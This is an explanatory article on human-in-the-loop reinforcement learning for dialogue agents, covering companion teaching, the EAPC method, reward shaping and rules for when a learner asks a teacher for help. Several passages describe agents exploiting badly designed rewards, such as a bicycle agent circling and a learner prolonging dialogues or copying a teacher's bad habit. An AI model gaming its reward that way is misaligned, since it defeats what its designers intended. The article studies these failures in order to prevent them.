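# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning for dialogue systems: when a learner should ask a human teacher for correction

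## How a dialogue agent learns by reward, and what a teacher adds

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that talks with a person to get a particular job done, such as finding a restaurant or changing a flight. Because somebody can check afterwards whether the user reached their goal, developers can train the system by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, collects points for good results and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The program has to make mistakes before it can learn from them, and if it learns on live users, they sit through those mistakes. Human-in-the-loop methods add a teacher who corrects or scores the learner during the conversation. A teacher's time costs money, so the learner also needs an asking rule, which determines when it requests help.

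### Inside a dialogue system

*A Survey on Dialog Management* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2020) splits the classic dialogue system into four modules that run one after another. Language understanding turns the user's words into labelled values such as "food = Chinese". State tracking combines those values with information from earlier turns to update the dialogue state, the system's running record of what the user wants. The dialogue policy uses that record to choose the next action, such as a question, a confirmation or an offer. Language generation turns the action into a sentence. A phone system also needs speech recognition before these modules and speech synthesis after them.

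The record has to hold probabilities because speech recognisers make errors. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) puts the word error rate at the time at 15% to 30% in places such as cars and public spaces. The systems it reviews track many possible interpretations of the user's words, each with a probability, and the policy chooses its action from the whole distribution instead of only the most likely interpretation.

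Suppose a user wants a Chinese restaurant in the north of Cambridge but begins by asking only for somewhere to eat. No slot (a blank that a value can fill, such as food or area) has a value yet, so the policy asks what kind of food the user wants. The user says "Chinese" over traffic noise. The tracker assigns a probability of 0.55 to Chinese, 0.25 to Japanese, and 0.20 to the possibility that the user has not named a food. The probability of Chinese is still low, so the policy's second action is to ask, "Chinese, is that right?"

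The user says yes. Suppose the recogniser returns "yes" nine times in ten when the user wants Chinese food and one time in ten when they do not. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of Chinese from 0.55 to (0.55 × 0.9) / (0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1) = 0.495 / 0.540, or about 0.92. The system next asks for the area. The answer is poorly recognised, leaving north at 0.45 and south at 0.40, so the system's fourth action is to ask which of the two the user meant. The user repeats "north", and on the fifth turn the system offers a Chinese restaurant in the north.

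Dai and colleagues found in 2020 that industry still rarely used a single model to go straight from the user's words to the reply. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes how pretrained language models came to absorb all four modules. These models must still choose between asking and acting. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) gave nine language models dialogues that open with a deliberately incomplete request and continue with two follow-ups. The best agent resolved 69.6% of single requests but only 39.8% of whole dialogues. Compounding is enough to explain that gap, because three requests at 69.6% each would all succeed about 34% of the time if failures were independent.

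### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning treats a dialogue as a sequence of steps. At each turn, the learner, or student, is in a dialogue state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. In *Affordable On-line Dialogue Policy Learning* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2017), the reward was −1 for every turn and +30 at the end of a successful dialogue. Rewards like these, which come from the user or the task, are called extrinsic rewards.

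The restaurant search above succeeded in five turns, so its return, the sum of its rewards, is 5 × (−1) + 30 = 25. If the user had hung up after three turns, the return would have been −3. These rewards favor success much more than speed. Chang and colleagues capped dialogues at twenty turns, so even the slowest success has a return of 10, while every failure has a negative return.

Many systems also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward k turns ahead by γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the five-turn search would be worth about 15.6 at its start. Chang and colleagues set γ to 1, so a reward counts the same whenever it comes.

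To choose an action, the student estimates the total future reward it would get from taking each action a in its current state s. This estimate is called a Q-value, written Q(s, a). In the fourth turn of the search, for example, the system could not tell north from south. If it asks which one, it loses one point for the question and another for the offer that follows, then gains 30, for a total of 28. If we assume that an offer in the wrong area makes the user hang up, offering a restaurant in the north straight away would return 29 with probability 0.45 and −1 otherwise, an average of 12.5. Asking is therefore better, but an untrained student knows neither value and has to estimate both from experience.

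In a deep Q-network, a neural network with weights θ does the estimating. It takes in the dialogue state and puts out one Q-value for every action. After each turn the system stores the step (s, a, r, s′) in a replay memory, and training draws small random batches from it. The random draw matters because neighbouring turns of a dialogue resemble one another, and a network that trains on them in order becomes unstable. For each step in the batch, training computes a target

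y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), taking the maximum over all next actions a′,

and then adjusts θ to reduce the average of (y − Q(s, a; θ))². On the last turn there is no next state, and the target is just r. The weights θ⁻ belong to an older copy of the network, which the system refreshes only every so often, so that the target stays put while the network moves towards it.

Suppose the student asked "north or south?" and received −1, and the older copy rates the best action in the next state at 20. With γ = 1, the target is 19. If the current estimate is 12, the error is 7, and training adjusts the weights slightly to raise the estimate towards 19. Learning is slow because it takes many such adjustments for the +30 at the end of a dialogue to affect the estimates for earlier turns. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues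 say that probabilistic systems like these usually need around 100,000 dialogues.

The student also has to explore, because it cannot learn the value of an action it never takes. A common method is to take the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random one with some small probability ε. Gašić and colleagues object that this works badly with real customers, since the random action can be one that the system already has good reason to rate as poor. Their alternative keeps a mean and a variance for every Q-value, draws one sample per action and takes the action with the highest sample. The system therefore still tries actions whose value is uncertain but rarely repeats ones that have clearly failed.

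### The restaurant task of 2017

Chang and colleagues were part of a Shanghai Jiao Tong University group that published three papers on teaching dialogue agents in 2017, all using the same restaurant search as the test. The other two are *On-line Dialogue Policy Learning with Companion Teaching* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2017) and *Agent-Aware Dropout DQN for Safe and Efficient On-line Dialogue Policy Learning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2017).

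The user is looking for a restaurant in Cambridge, England. The task has seven slots. Four constrain the search (area, food, price range and name), and the user can request the other three (address, phone number and postcode) but not search by them. The policy picks from 16 summary actions, listed in full in *Supplementary Materials for Agent-Aware Dropout DQN* by Chen, Zhou and colleagues. One asks the user to repeat. Three request a value for area, food or price range. Four confirm the most likely value of a constraining slot, and another four ask the user to choose between two values for it. The last four offer a venue that matches one, two, three or four constraints. For each constraining slot, the dialogue state holds the probability of each candidate value and the probability that the user has not mentioned the slot. The system uses a value in the database search once it is more likely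 than "not mentioned".

The rewards differ a little between the papers. Chen, Yang and colleagues, like Chang and colleagues, used −1 for each turn and +30 for success. The dropout paper used −0.05 and +1, so its penalty per turn is a twentieth of the reward for success instead of a thirtieth.

In all three experiments, the diner was played by a user simulator, a program that lets thousands of dialogues run unattended, and no person took part. All three papers used the agenda-based design from *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, by Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues. The simulator starts each dialogue with a random goal, made up of constraints and facts to find out. It turns the goal into a stack of things to say and takes one or more items off the top each turn. What the system says can add new items. In the paper's sample dialogue, the goal is a central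 bar that serves beer. The system mistakes this for a request for a wine bar and asks about the price range. The simulator puts "cheap" on the stack and then a correction on top of it, so it corrects the system first and gives the price a turn later.

Developers imitate mishearing by putting an error model between the simulated user and the tracker. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017) describes the error model in the toolkit PyDial, which adds noise to turn the user's true message into a list of guesses, each with a confidence score. The dropout paper and the paper by Chang and colleagues both report an error model, but the paper by Chen, Yang and colleagues does not mention one.

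There is some direct evidence that a policy trained only on such a user can work with real people. Schatzmann and colleagues trained a policy on their simulator, with hand-set parameters, and then let 40 people talk to it. It recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 dialogues, although the recogniser got almost 30% of words wrong. However, *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation* (2018) reports that policies trained on a simulator learned from recordings of real users did better than policies trained on the agenda-based one, including with real people. So the agenda-based simulator is good enough to train a usable policy, but success rates measured on it reflect an unusually orderly user.

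Developers of language-model agents still train them on simulated users, who can still behave differently from real ones. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained agents on airline customer service with a language model playing the customer, and raised one model's score from 58.0% to 69.5%. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) addresses the fact that such simulated customers usually know their whole task. Agents trained on customers who left information out served those customers no better than agents trained on ideal ones.

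### The cold start

At the beginning, the network's weights are arbitrary, and so are its choices. Gašić and colleagues tested a random policy in a telephone system that gave information on pubs and restaurants. The callers were real people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and given tasks. The policy fully completed 17.7% of tasks over 114 calls. In one early call during training, a caller asked for a pub with a television, got a suggestion, and then asked whether it allowed children. The system read out the phone number. When the caller repeated the question, it asked whether they were looking for something with children, and by the end of the call it was confirming a request for a French restaurant.

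Chen, Yang and colleagues distinguish two demands on a system that learns while serving users. They define efficiency as how long the system takes to reach a satisfactory level, and safety as whether its service is acceptable in the meantime. They argue that efficiency cannot make up for a lack of safety, because a bad early policy drives away the users whose dialogues it needs in order to improve. Chang and colleagues call this a "vicious cycle". Their example of an early failure is a policy that keeps asking the user to repeat whenever recognition is doubtful, until the user gives up.

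One answer is to train on a simulator first, though a policy that works there may not work with the public. Another is to learn faster. The telephone system of Gašić and colleagues started from a random policy, and after 680 calls its ratings from callers did not differ significantly from those of a policy trained on a simulator. This is strong evidence against the need for a teacher, although callers who have signed up to do tasks will tolerate more than customers will. The argument for the cycle itself is also stronger than the evidence for it. In the Shanghai experiments a simulated user could abandon a dialogue, but the next dialogue always began on schedule, so none of the three papers measured users staying away.

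### Two channels for a teacher

The Shanghai group's remedy is to add a teacher to the conversation as a third party. The teacher sees the same dialogue state as the student. Chen, Yang and colleagues argue that this is realistic because call-centre staff already work from database results and often pick their replies from a list of suggestions.

Before the system replies, the teacher can supply an example action, which goes to the user in place of the student's own. Or the teacher can let the student's action stand and give critic advice, an extra reward or penalty for that action. The dropout paper calls this intrinsic reward, which elsewhere in reinforcement learning often means a reward for curiosity; the other two papers call it an extra reward. An example action spares the current user a mistake, while critic advice comes after the action and can only improve later choices. Extra rewards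 also need careful design. When Modecrua and colleagues added naively designed rewards for individual turns, with no teacher involved, performance fell by as much as 14 percentage points.

In all three experiments, the teacher was simulated by a program instead of being a person. Chang and colleagues used an already trained policy that succeeded in about 78% of dialogues, as did Chen, Yang and colleagues. In the dropout paper, the teacher was a set of hand-written rules that succeeded in 69.5%.

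Either the teacher or the student has to start the exchange. A teacher who watches every turn can catch errors the student doesn't suspect, but has to pay attention even through long stretches when nothing goes wrong. Chang and colleagues reject this as too burdensome for real use and have the student ask instead, which leaves the teacher free between requests. But the student can only ask about errors it detects, so it won't ask when it is confidently wrong.

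### When a question is worth its cost

The basic decision fits in one line of arithmetic. Suppose the student would choose the right action with probability p, and the teacher with probability q. A wrong action costs L, and a question costs c in the same units. A student that acts alone has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. If it asks and follows the answer, the expected loss is (1 − q)L + c. Asking is the cheaper course when

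(q − p)L > c.

If the teacher is always right (q = 1), an error carries a penalty of 10 and a question carries a penalty of 2, the student should ask when (1 − p) × 10 is more than 2, that is, when p is below 0.8. If the teacher is right only nine times in ten, the threshold drops to 0.7. In general, the threshold is q − c/L, where c is the penalty for asking and L is the penalty for an error. The student should therefore ask less often if the teacher is less reliable or the penalty for asking is larger, and more often if the penalty for an error is larger.

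Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a more general form of this comparison to language-model agents that ask users to clarify a request. The agent estimates how well its best action would do after each possible answer and averages over the answers. It then subtracts the value of acting at once, and asks only if the difference is larger than the penalty for asking. If a correct action is worth 0 and a wrong one −L, and the answer raises the chance of acting correctly from p to q, the difference is (q − p)L.

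Dong and colleagues argue against the common practice of asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold. By the formula, with q = 1 and a penalty of 0.5 per question, the student should ask below p = 0.5 when the penalty for an error is 1, but below p = 0.95 when it is 10, so no single threshold suits both cases. They tested this with a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point each, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their agent scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed threshold. Over all their tasks, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

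A working system never observes p, so it has to use a certainty, a number it computes for how sure it is of its own decision. If the certainty is 0.9 in situations where the student is right 60% of the time, a student that asks for help only when its certainty is below 0.8 won't ask in those situations, even though it needs help.

The cost of asking, c, also varies. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study several agents that share one person, who is available only now and then and answers one question at a time. A question from one agent delays the others, so its cost depends on which agents are waiting, and they prove that no ranking computed for each agent separately is optimal. They also find that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because the answer can arrive while it works. Over 864 synthetic cases, a policy that accounted for how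 pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard asking rules. Their model assumes the easy case, in which the person's answers are always correct (q = 1).

For a student that is still learning, the one-step rule's biggest omission is that the teacher's answer can also improve later turns. With the earlier penalties of 10 points for an error and 2 for a question, a student at p = 0.85 saves 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points on this turn by asking. That is less than the 2-point penalty, so under the one-step rule the student should go ahead alone. But if the correction raises its chance of being right in that situation from 0.85 to 0.90, and the situation comes up in 40 later dialogues, asking saves another 0.05 × 10 × 40 = 20 points. Near the end of training, with only two such dialogues left, the same correction would save one more point, for a total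 of 2.5, slightly more than the penalty for asking.

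## Companion teaching: corrected actions and extra rewards during the dialogue

Chen, Yang and colleagues used the term companion teaching for a set-up with a student, a user and a teacher. The teacher follows the conversation and can step in at any turn to keep it from failing. Most earlier methods involved people only in whole dialogues, either by giving the system recorded conversations between humans or by scoring a conversation after it ended. Companion teaching is meant for human teachers, but no people took part in the experiment.

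### Two switches

The teacher has two switches, one for each channel. The first selects whether the student's or the teacher's action goes to the user, and the second turns the extra reward on or off. If the user receives the student's action and the extra reward is off, the system is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

This assumes that a person can work from the dialogue state. In support, Chen, Yang and colleagues note that call-centre staff pick replies from a list and work from database results. The first habit is more convincing because it is close to choosing one of the 16 summary actions. The second is weaker evidence because staff who hear the caller can notice that the recogniser got a word wrong, whereas a teacher who sees only the dialogue state has the same wrong probabilities as the student.

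In the fourth turn of the restaurant search, the tracker gives north a probability of 0.45 and south 0.40, and the untrained student might choose to offer a restaurant in the north. Under critic advice, the system makes the offer and the teacher then deducts a point. More than half the time, the user has by then heard about a restaurant in the wrong area. If the teacher gives an example action instead, the system asks "north or south?" and the user never sees the mistake. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) raises this problem of late correction for extra rewards in general. There is also some evidence that criticism is less useful when treated as a reward. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) reports that studies from 2008 and 2010 found that learners benefit more if they treat it as information about which action to take.

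Giving an example action takes the teacher longer than judging one, because the teacher must find the right action among 16. Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they set the teaching budget in turns, so a judgement and a correction use up the same amount of it in their experiment.

### How a taught action enters learning

When the system sends the teacher's action to the user, it also stores the action in the replay memory as if the student had tried it while exploring. A deep Q-network can learn from such a step because its target does not depend on who chose the action. The reward still comes from the user and the task. If the teacher's action keeps leading to failed dialogues, its Q-value falls, and the student learns to avoid it. Chen, Yang and colleagues contrast this with a type of imitation learning in which the learner tries to infer the teacher's reward.

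Suppose the student rates offering the northern restaurant at 15 and asking "north or south?" at 9, and the teacher makes the student ask. If the target for asking is 19, training raises the value of asking from 9 towards 19, and after enough steps the student rates asking above offering.

Suppose the student had instead rated the offer at 35, which is more than the total reward any dialogue can give. Raising the value of asking to 19 would still leave it below the offer, and the memory has no example of what follows a bad offer, because the teacher prevented it. The student may well make the offer as soon as the teacher leaves. The estimate will come down only if the student fails by itself or receives a penalty, which is a reason to use both corrected actions and extra rewards.

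### Example actions with predicted critique

The combined method is called "example action with predicted critique" (EAPC). It also uses the teacher's examples to train a predictor of what the teacher would do, which keeps scoring the student after the teacher has left. Each turn runs as follows.

1. The student picks an action for the current dialogue state.
2. If the teacher is present, the teacher's action replaces the student's, and the step earns an extra reward of +δ, where δ is a positive constant. The system adds the dialogue state and the teacher's action to a collection of examples.
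3. Once there are enough examples, the system trains the predictor on them. For any dialogue state, the predictor gives the teacher's most probable action and its probability, p. The system retrains it at intervals as more examples come in.
4. If the teacher is absent, the student's own action goes to the user. It earns +δp if it matches the prediction and −δp if it does not. Until the predictor has been trained, the extra reward is zero.
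5. The system adds the extra reward to the ordinary one, stores the step in the replay memory and updates the student.

The paper's pseudocode differs from this at step 2, where it stores the student's action for training the predictor, although the text says the examples come from the teacher. A predictor trained on the student's actions would learn to predict an untrained policy's actions and then reward the student for repeating them. The condition for retraining also looks wrong. It divides the retraining interval by the number of examples instead of the other way round, so retraining would stop once the number of examples exceeded the interval. Both are probably misprints, but they matter to anyone who implements the method from the pseudocode.

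### The pressure for short dialogues

Chen, Yang and colleagues set δ to 1, the same size as the penalty for a turn. The rewards before the end of the dialogue are then:

| Turn | Extra reward | Total with the −1 turn penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher supplies the action | +1 | 0 |
| Student matches the prediction, p = 0.8 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Student departs from the prediction, p = 0.8 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
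| No teacher and no predictor yet | 0 | −1 |

Chang and colleagues explain that the turn penalty is meant to encourage short dialogues. With the ordinary rewards, a success in five turns returns 25 and a success in fifteen returns 15, a difference of 10 points. If the student matches the prediction at p = 0.8 on every turn, the returns are 29 and 27, a difference of only 2. If the teacher supplies every action, both dialogues return 30. The extra rewards therefore remove most or all of the incentive to finish quickly when the student follows the teacher, and almost double it when the student departs from the teacher.

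A larger δ would be worse. With δ = 2 and p = 0.8, each matching turn would earn a net +0.6, so a dialogue that failed after twenty such turns would still return 12, and the student would gain reward by prolonging it. This can't happen with δ = 1, because p is never more than 1 and so no turn before the last can earn more than 0. The weakened penalty does little harm if the teacher finishes dialogues quickly, since a student that copies the teacher will do the same. The experiment didn't test this, because it measured success rates and not dialogue length.

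### When extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of states. Every step costs 1 point, a step forward earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal pays 100. A step forward and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point together, so the agent can earn more by moving back and forth forever than by finishing.

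Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and set the extra reward for moving from s to s′ to

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential in the bicycle example rises by 3 with each state along the row, a step forward earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back earns −1 − 3 = −4. The round trip totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

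The proof is that the terms cancel. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a dialogue of T turns add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero wherever a dialogue can end, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the student does. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the final potential must not depend on the student's actions. If a successful ending had a higher potential than a failed one, the total extra reward would no longer be the same for every policy.

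Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task, but relying on it requires a separate argument.

EAPC does not meet the condition. A difference in potential depends only on the states before and after the action, so if confirming "Chinese" and asking "Chinese or Japanese?" led to the same next state, potential-based shaping would give them the same extra reward. Under EAPC, the action that matches the prediction earns +0.8 and the other earns −0.8. The extra rewards also don't cancel over a dialogue, since five matching turns earn 4 points and ten earn 8.

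Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) extended potential-based shaping to advice about actions. Their version lets the potential depend on the action as well as the state, so the extra reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that this lowers each learned Q-value by Φ(s, a). Because Φ(s, a) varies by action, the student has to add it back before comparing Q-values. EAPC's rewards are not differences of potentials, and its student makes no such correction.

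### What a mediocre teacher does to the student

If the teacher always takes the best action, breaking the condition does little harm, because the bonus pushes the student towards what it should do anyway. It does more harm when the teacher has bad habits. Suppose the teacher always confirms before making an offer. In some dialogue state, an immediate offer would succeed 95% of the time, for an average return of 0.95 × 30 − 1 = 27.5. Confirming first would raise the success rate to 97% but take another turn, lowering the average return to 0.97 × 30 − 2 = 27.1.

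With predicted critique at p = 0.8, the immediate offer loses 0.8 and drops to 26.7. The confirmation and the offer after it each gain 0.8, bringing the slower route to 28.7. The student learns the teacher's habit, and more experience won't change this, because the habit earns more under the new rewards. When two actions take the same number of turns and differ only in this choice, the bonus can reverse any advantage smaller than 2δp. Here that threshold is 1.6 points, equivalent to about five percentage points in success rate.

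The probability p does not protect against this because it reflects how predictable the teacher is, and a teacher who makes the same mistake every time is very predictable. A teacher who is right on average but picks among several good actions gets a lower p and has less influence.

Example actions without the extra reward don't have this problem. They change what the student tries but not the reward function, so the best policy stays the same, and a student that keeps exploring can outperform its teacher.

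Other designs keep the extra reward but tie it more closely to the harm an action does. *Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation* (2020) describes three penalties that a trained adviser could impose. The first is a fixed −10 for any action other than the one the adviser rates highest, the second applies only to the worst of the four available actions, and the third is proportional to how much worse the adviser rates the chosen action than the best one. EAPC is closest to the fixed penalty. Suppose the teacher rates asking "north or south?" at 28, confirming north at 27 and offering a northern restaurant at 12.5. With p = 0.8, EAPC deducts 0.8 for either the confirmation or the offer. A proportional penalty of a tenth of the difference in ratings would deduct 0.1 for the confirmation and 1.55 for the offer.

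A change of baseline makes the proportional design safe in theory even with a mediocre teacher. Let V_T(s) be the average return if the teacher handles the rest of the dialogue, and Q_T(s, a) the average return if the student takes action a now and the teacher handles everything after it. Set the extra reward to k · [Q_T(s, a) − V_T(s)], with k positive. With γ = 1, Q_T(s, a) is the average of r + V_T(s′), so on average the extra reward equals

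k · r + k · [V_T(s′) − V_T(s)].

The first term only scales up the ordinary reward, and the second is a difference in potential, so the best policy stays the same. In the example of the cautious teacher, confirming earns no extra reward and the immediate offer earns 0.4k, so the better action still has the higher return. However, the teacher needs accurate estimates of its own results. A trained policy might supply them, but we can hardly expect a person to do so at every turn.

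Behboudian and colleagues looked for a method that would accept any advice, speed up learning when the advice is good, and still find the best policy when it is bad. They first tested a method from 2015 that converts arbitrary advice into potentials. The learner never settled on the shortest route across a grid of four squares when the adviser rewarded moves away from the goal, and more random exploration did not help. They traced the failure to an error in the original proof. After they corrected the error, the learner found the shortest route, but good advice now made it learn more slowly than no advice.

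Their own method, PIES, does not change the task's rewards. The learner keeps a separate estimate A(s, a) of the advice it would collect in future and picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ξ · A(s, a). The weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes, so the advice directly affects only early choices. PIES found the best route despite the bad adviser and learned faster with the good one. However, they made ξ reach zero ten times sooner for the bad adviser, which requires knowing how good the adviser is. EAPC does not fade out its predictor, so the predictor influences the learner throughout training.

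Potential-based shaping also wears off, in a sense, because the advice acts like a set of starting values that experience can overwrite. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose Q-values start at the potentials. Bahrpeyma cautions that the proof covers learners that keep a table of values and may not carry over to neural networks. Safe shaping may also be useless, since Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that how much it helps depends on the initial Q-values and the task's own rewards.

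### The experiment

Chen, Yang and colleagues compared EAPC with critic advice alone, example actions alone and no teaching in the simulated restaurant task. The teacher was the trained policy with the 78% success rate. It had a budget of 1,500 turns and helped the student on every turn until that ran out, so there was no rule for when to ask. After that, the only help was the predictor's scores in EAPC. They trained each student for about 6,000 dialogues, repeated everything three times, and tested a copy of the policy on 1,000 dialogues after every 500 training dialogues.

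After 500 dialogues, the EAPC student succeeded in nearly 70% of test dialogues. The paper reports this as 22.4% above no teaching and about 10% above example actions alone. The untaught student's success rate was therefore about 47% if these are percentage points, or about 57% if they are relative differences. Either gain is large for a teacher who was present for only 1,500 turns, which is about 300 dialogues, or 5% of the training, if a dialogue takes about five turns.

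The advantage over example actions alone is the best evidence that the predictor helps, because both students had the same number of taught turns. The predictor probably had only about 200 dialogues to produce that advantage. Because all the teaching came at the start, the system used predicted scores only after the last example, when the predictor no longer changed. If the teacher taught intermittently, the system would keep retraining the predictor, and the replay memory would hold scores from several versions of it.

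Safety was measured by the success rate that users experienced during training, averaged over the previous 1,000 dialogues. With EAPC it stayed above 70% throughout, and example actions alone did about as well. So the protection seems to come mainly from the example actions, while the predicted critique makes learning faster. But the average can make both methods look safer than they were, because it includes the dialogues that the teacher handled. If the teacher succeeded in 78% of the first 300 dialogues and the student in only 60% of the next 200, the average at dialogue 500 would still be 70.8%. Users who arrived just after the teacher left could therefore have had noticeably worse service than the average indicates.

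Chang and colleagues, from the same group, later criticised how the original framework judges success. The system itself decides by a few simple rules whether a dialogue succeeded, and a wrong decision would teach the student the wrong lesson. They argue that the user or the teacher should decide. Chen, Yang and colleagues name the lack of real teachers as a limitation of their own work, and say that doing all the teaching at the start may be uneconomic. A student that is still learning the basics uses up help on turns it would have got right, and has none left for the difficult cases it meets later.

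The experiment also could not show much harm from a mediocre teacher, because this teacher was about as good as the student was likely to become. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a policy trained on a version of the same task for 30,000 dialogues without a teacher reached a success rate of 76.9%. Testing whether EAPC holds a student back would require training one with a clearly worse teacher and checking whether it ends up performing worse than a student that had only example actions.

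### Companion teaching for the state tracker

Chen, Chen and colleagues used the same idea to train the state tracker. The teacher was again a program, in this case an existing tracker that combines hand-written rules with a formula fitted to data. It never replaced the student's output. At each turn, the system compared the student's probabilities with the teacher's and imposed a penalty of

−α · ‖b_student − b_teacher‖,

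where b stands for the list of probabilities, the double bars measure the distance between the two lists, and α sets how closely the student must follow the teacher. This is critic advice in a continuous form, and the student cannot avoid it by any means other than agreeing.

The other rewards were −0.05 for each turn and +1 for a successful dialogue. For the part of the tracker that follows what the user wants, α was 0.2 in the restaurant task, so a distance of 0.5 reduced the reward by 0.1, as much as two extra turns. The student could still increase its total reward by disagreeing with the teacher if that made the dialogue shorter or more successful. For the part that tracks how the user is searching, α was 4, so the same distance reduced the reward by 2, twice the reward for success. Learning that part separately did not improve on the teacher.

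A policy had already learned to work with the old tracker, and the new trackers first spent 1,000 dialogues imitating it. They then learned by reward, against a simulated user, in the restaurant task and in a harder tourism task with more slots and more misunderstandings. The results are averages over 25 runs:

| Task and tracker | Success | Turns per dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, old tracker | 76.9% | 5.0 |
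| Restaurants, new tracker | 77.5% | 4.5 |
| Tourism, old tracker | 74.4% | 6.6 |
| Tourism, new tracker | 71.3% | 4.1 |

In the tourism task, the success rate fell by three percentage points with the new tracker, but total reward rose because dialogues were more than two turns shorter on average. Users might not consider that an improvement. After another 30,000 dialogues of training with the new tracker, the policy's success rate rose to 79.5%, compared with 75.4% for a policy given the same extra training with the old one. In the restaurant task, the figures were 81.0% and 78.4%. A student under constant critic advice can therefore outperform its teacher, at least if the penalty for disagreement is small enough.

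They also ran the full tracker without the penalty. It started from the same 1,000 dialogues of imitation, but the system crashed during training in both tasks.

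## Spending a limited teaching budget: six rules for when to ask

In the first companion-teaching experiment, the teacher helped on every turn until the budget ran out. Chang and colleagues compared that asking rule with five others, combining each of the six with three ways of teaching: critic advice, example actions, and EAPC (example actions with predicted critique). Besides these 18 schemes, they also trained a student with no teacher. Each taught student could get help on up to 1,000 turns of the simulated restaurant task. As before, programs played both the teacher and the diner.

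Two of the rules ignore the state of the conversation. In early teaching, the student asks on every turn until the budget is gone. In random teaching, it asks with probability 0.6 on each turn. If dialogues last about five turns, early teaching uses up the budget in about 200 dialogues and random teaching in about 330, so even random teaching ends fairly soon. The other four rules depend on the student's Q-values.

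### One gap, two opposite rules

The importance rule and the uncertainty rule both use the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value in the current state:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a.

*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) traces this measure to *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996), where it represented the learner's confidence. When the gap is small, all actions look about equally good to the learner, so it should ask.

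Torrey and Taylor used the gap in the opposite way, giving advice when it was large. Their teacher was a trained program that watched another program learn Pac-Man and could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. The teacher computed the gap from its own trained Q-values, so a large gap meant that a wrong move could lose a lot of reward. This worked slightly but consistently better than giving all the advice at the start. Correcting only actual mistakes worked better still, but the student had to announce each move in advance.

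A human teacher can't watch every move, so in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) also tried letting the student apply the importance rule. The student then has to judge importance using its own unfinished estimates, which are the reason it needs a teacher. In their Pac-Man experiments, the best rule applied by the teacher brought students to 3,056 points after 200 games, against 2,688 for the runner-up. But the teacher had to look at about 72,400 game states, compared with at most 6,400 when the student asked for help.

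Chang and colleagues had the student apply both rules. It asks when the gap is above 5 under the importance rule and when the gap is below 10 under the uncertainty rule, so a gap between 5 and 10 triggers both.

The gap is a crude measure of doubt because it compares the best action with the worst and ignores the second best. Suppose the student rates asking "north or south?" at 28, confirming north at 27 and offering a northern restaurant at 12.5, with everything else in between. The top two are nearly tied, but the gap is 15.5, so the uncertainty rule does not trigger. One obviously bad action among the 16 is enough to widen the gap and make the student appear certain.

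The two rules also use the budget at different times. A new network tends to give all actions similar values, so the uncertainty rule should trigger immediately and the importance rule only after the values have spread out. This fits Chang and colleagues' observation that the importance rule used little of the budget at first.

Amir and colleagues expected the importance rule to work well in tasks with irreversible mistakes, such as being eaten by a ghost, and less well where mistakes are easy to undo. Mistakes in restaurant search are mostly easy to undo, because the system can usually clear up a misunderstanding by asking another question, which loses only one point.

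### Predicting that a dialogue will fail

A student can be unsure of its next action in a dialogue that will succeed anyway. Chang and colleagues therefore designed a rule, failure prognosis, that triggers a request when the student expects the dialogue to go badly. It needs a network that splits each Q-value in two:

Q(s, a) = Q_turn(s, a) + Q_succ(s, a).

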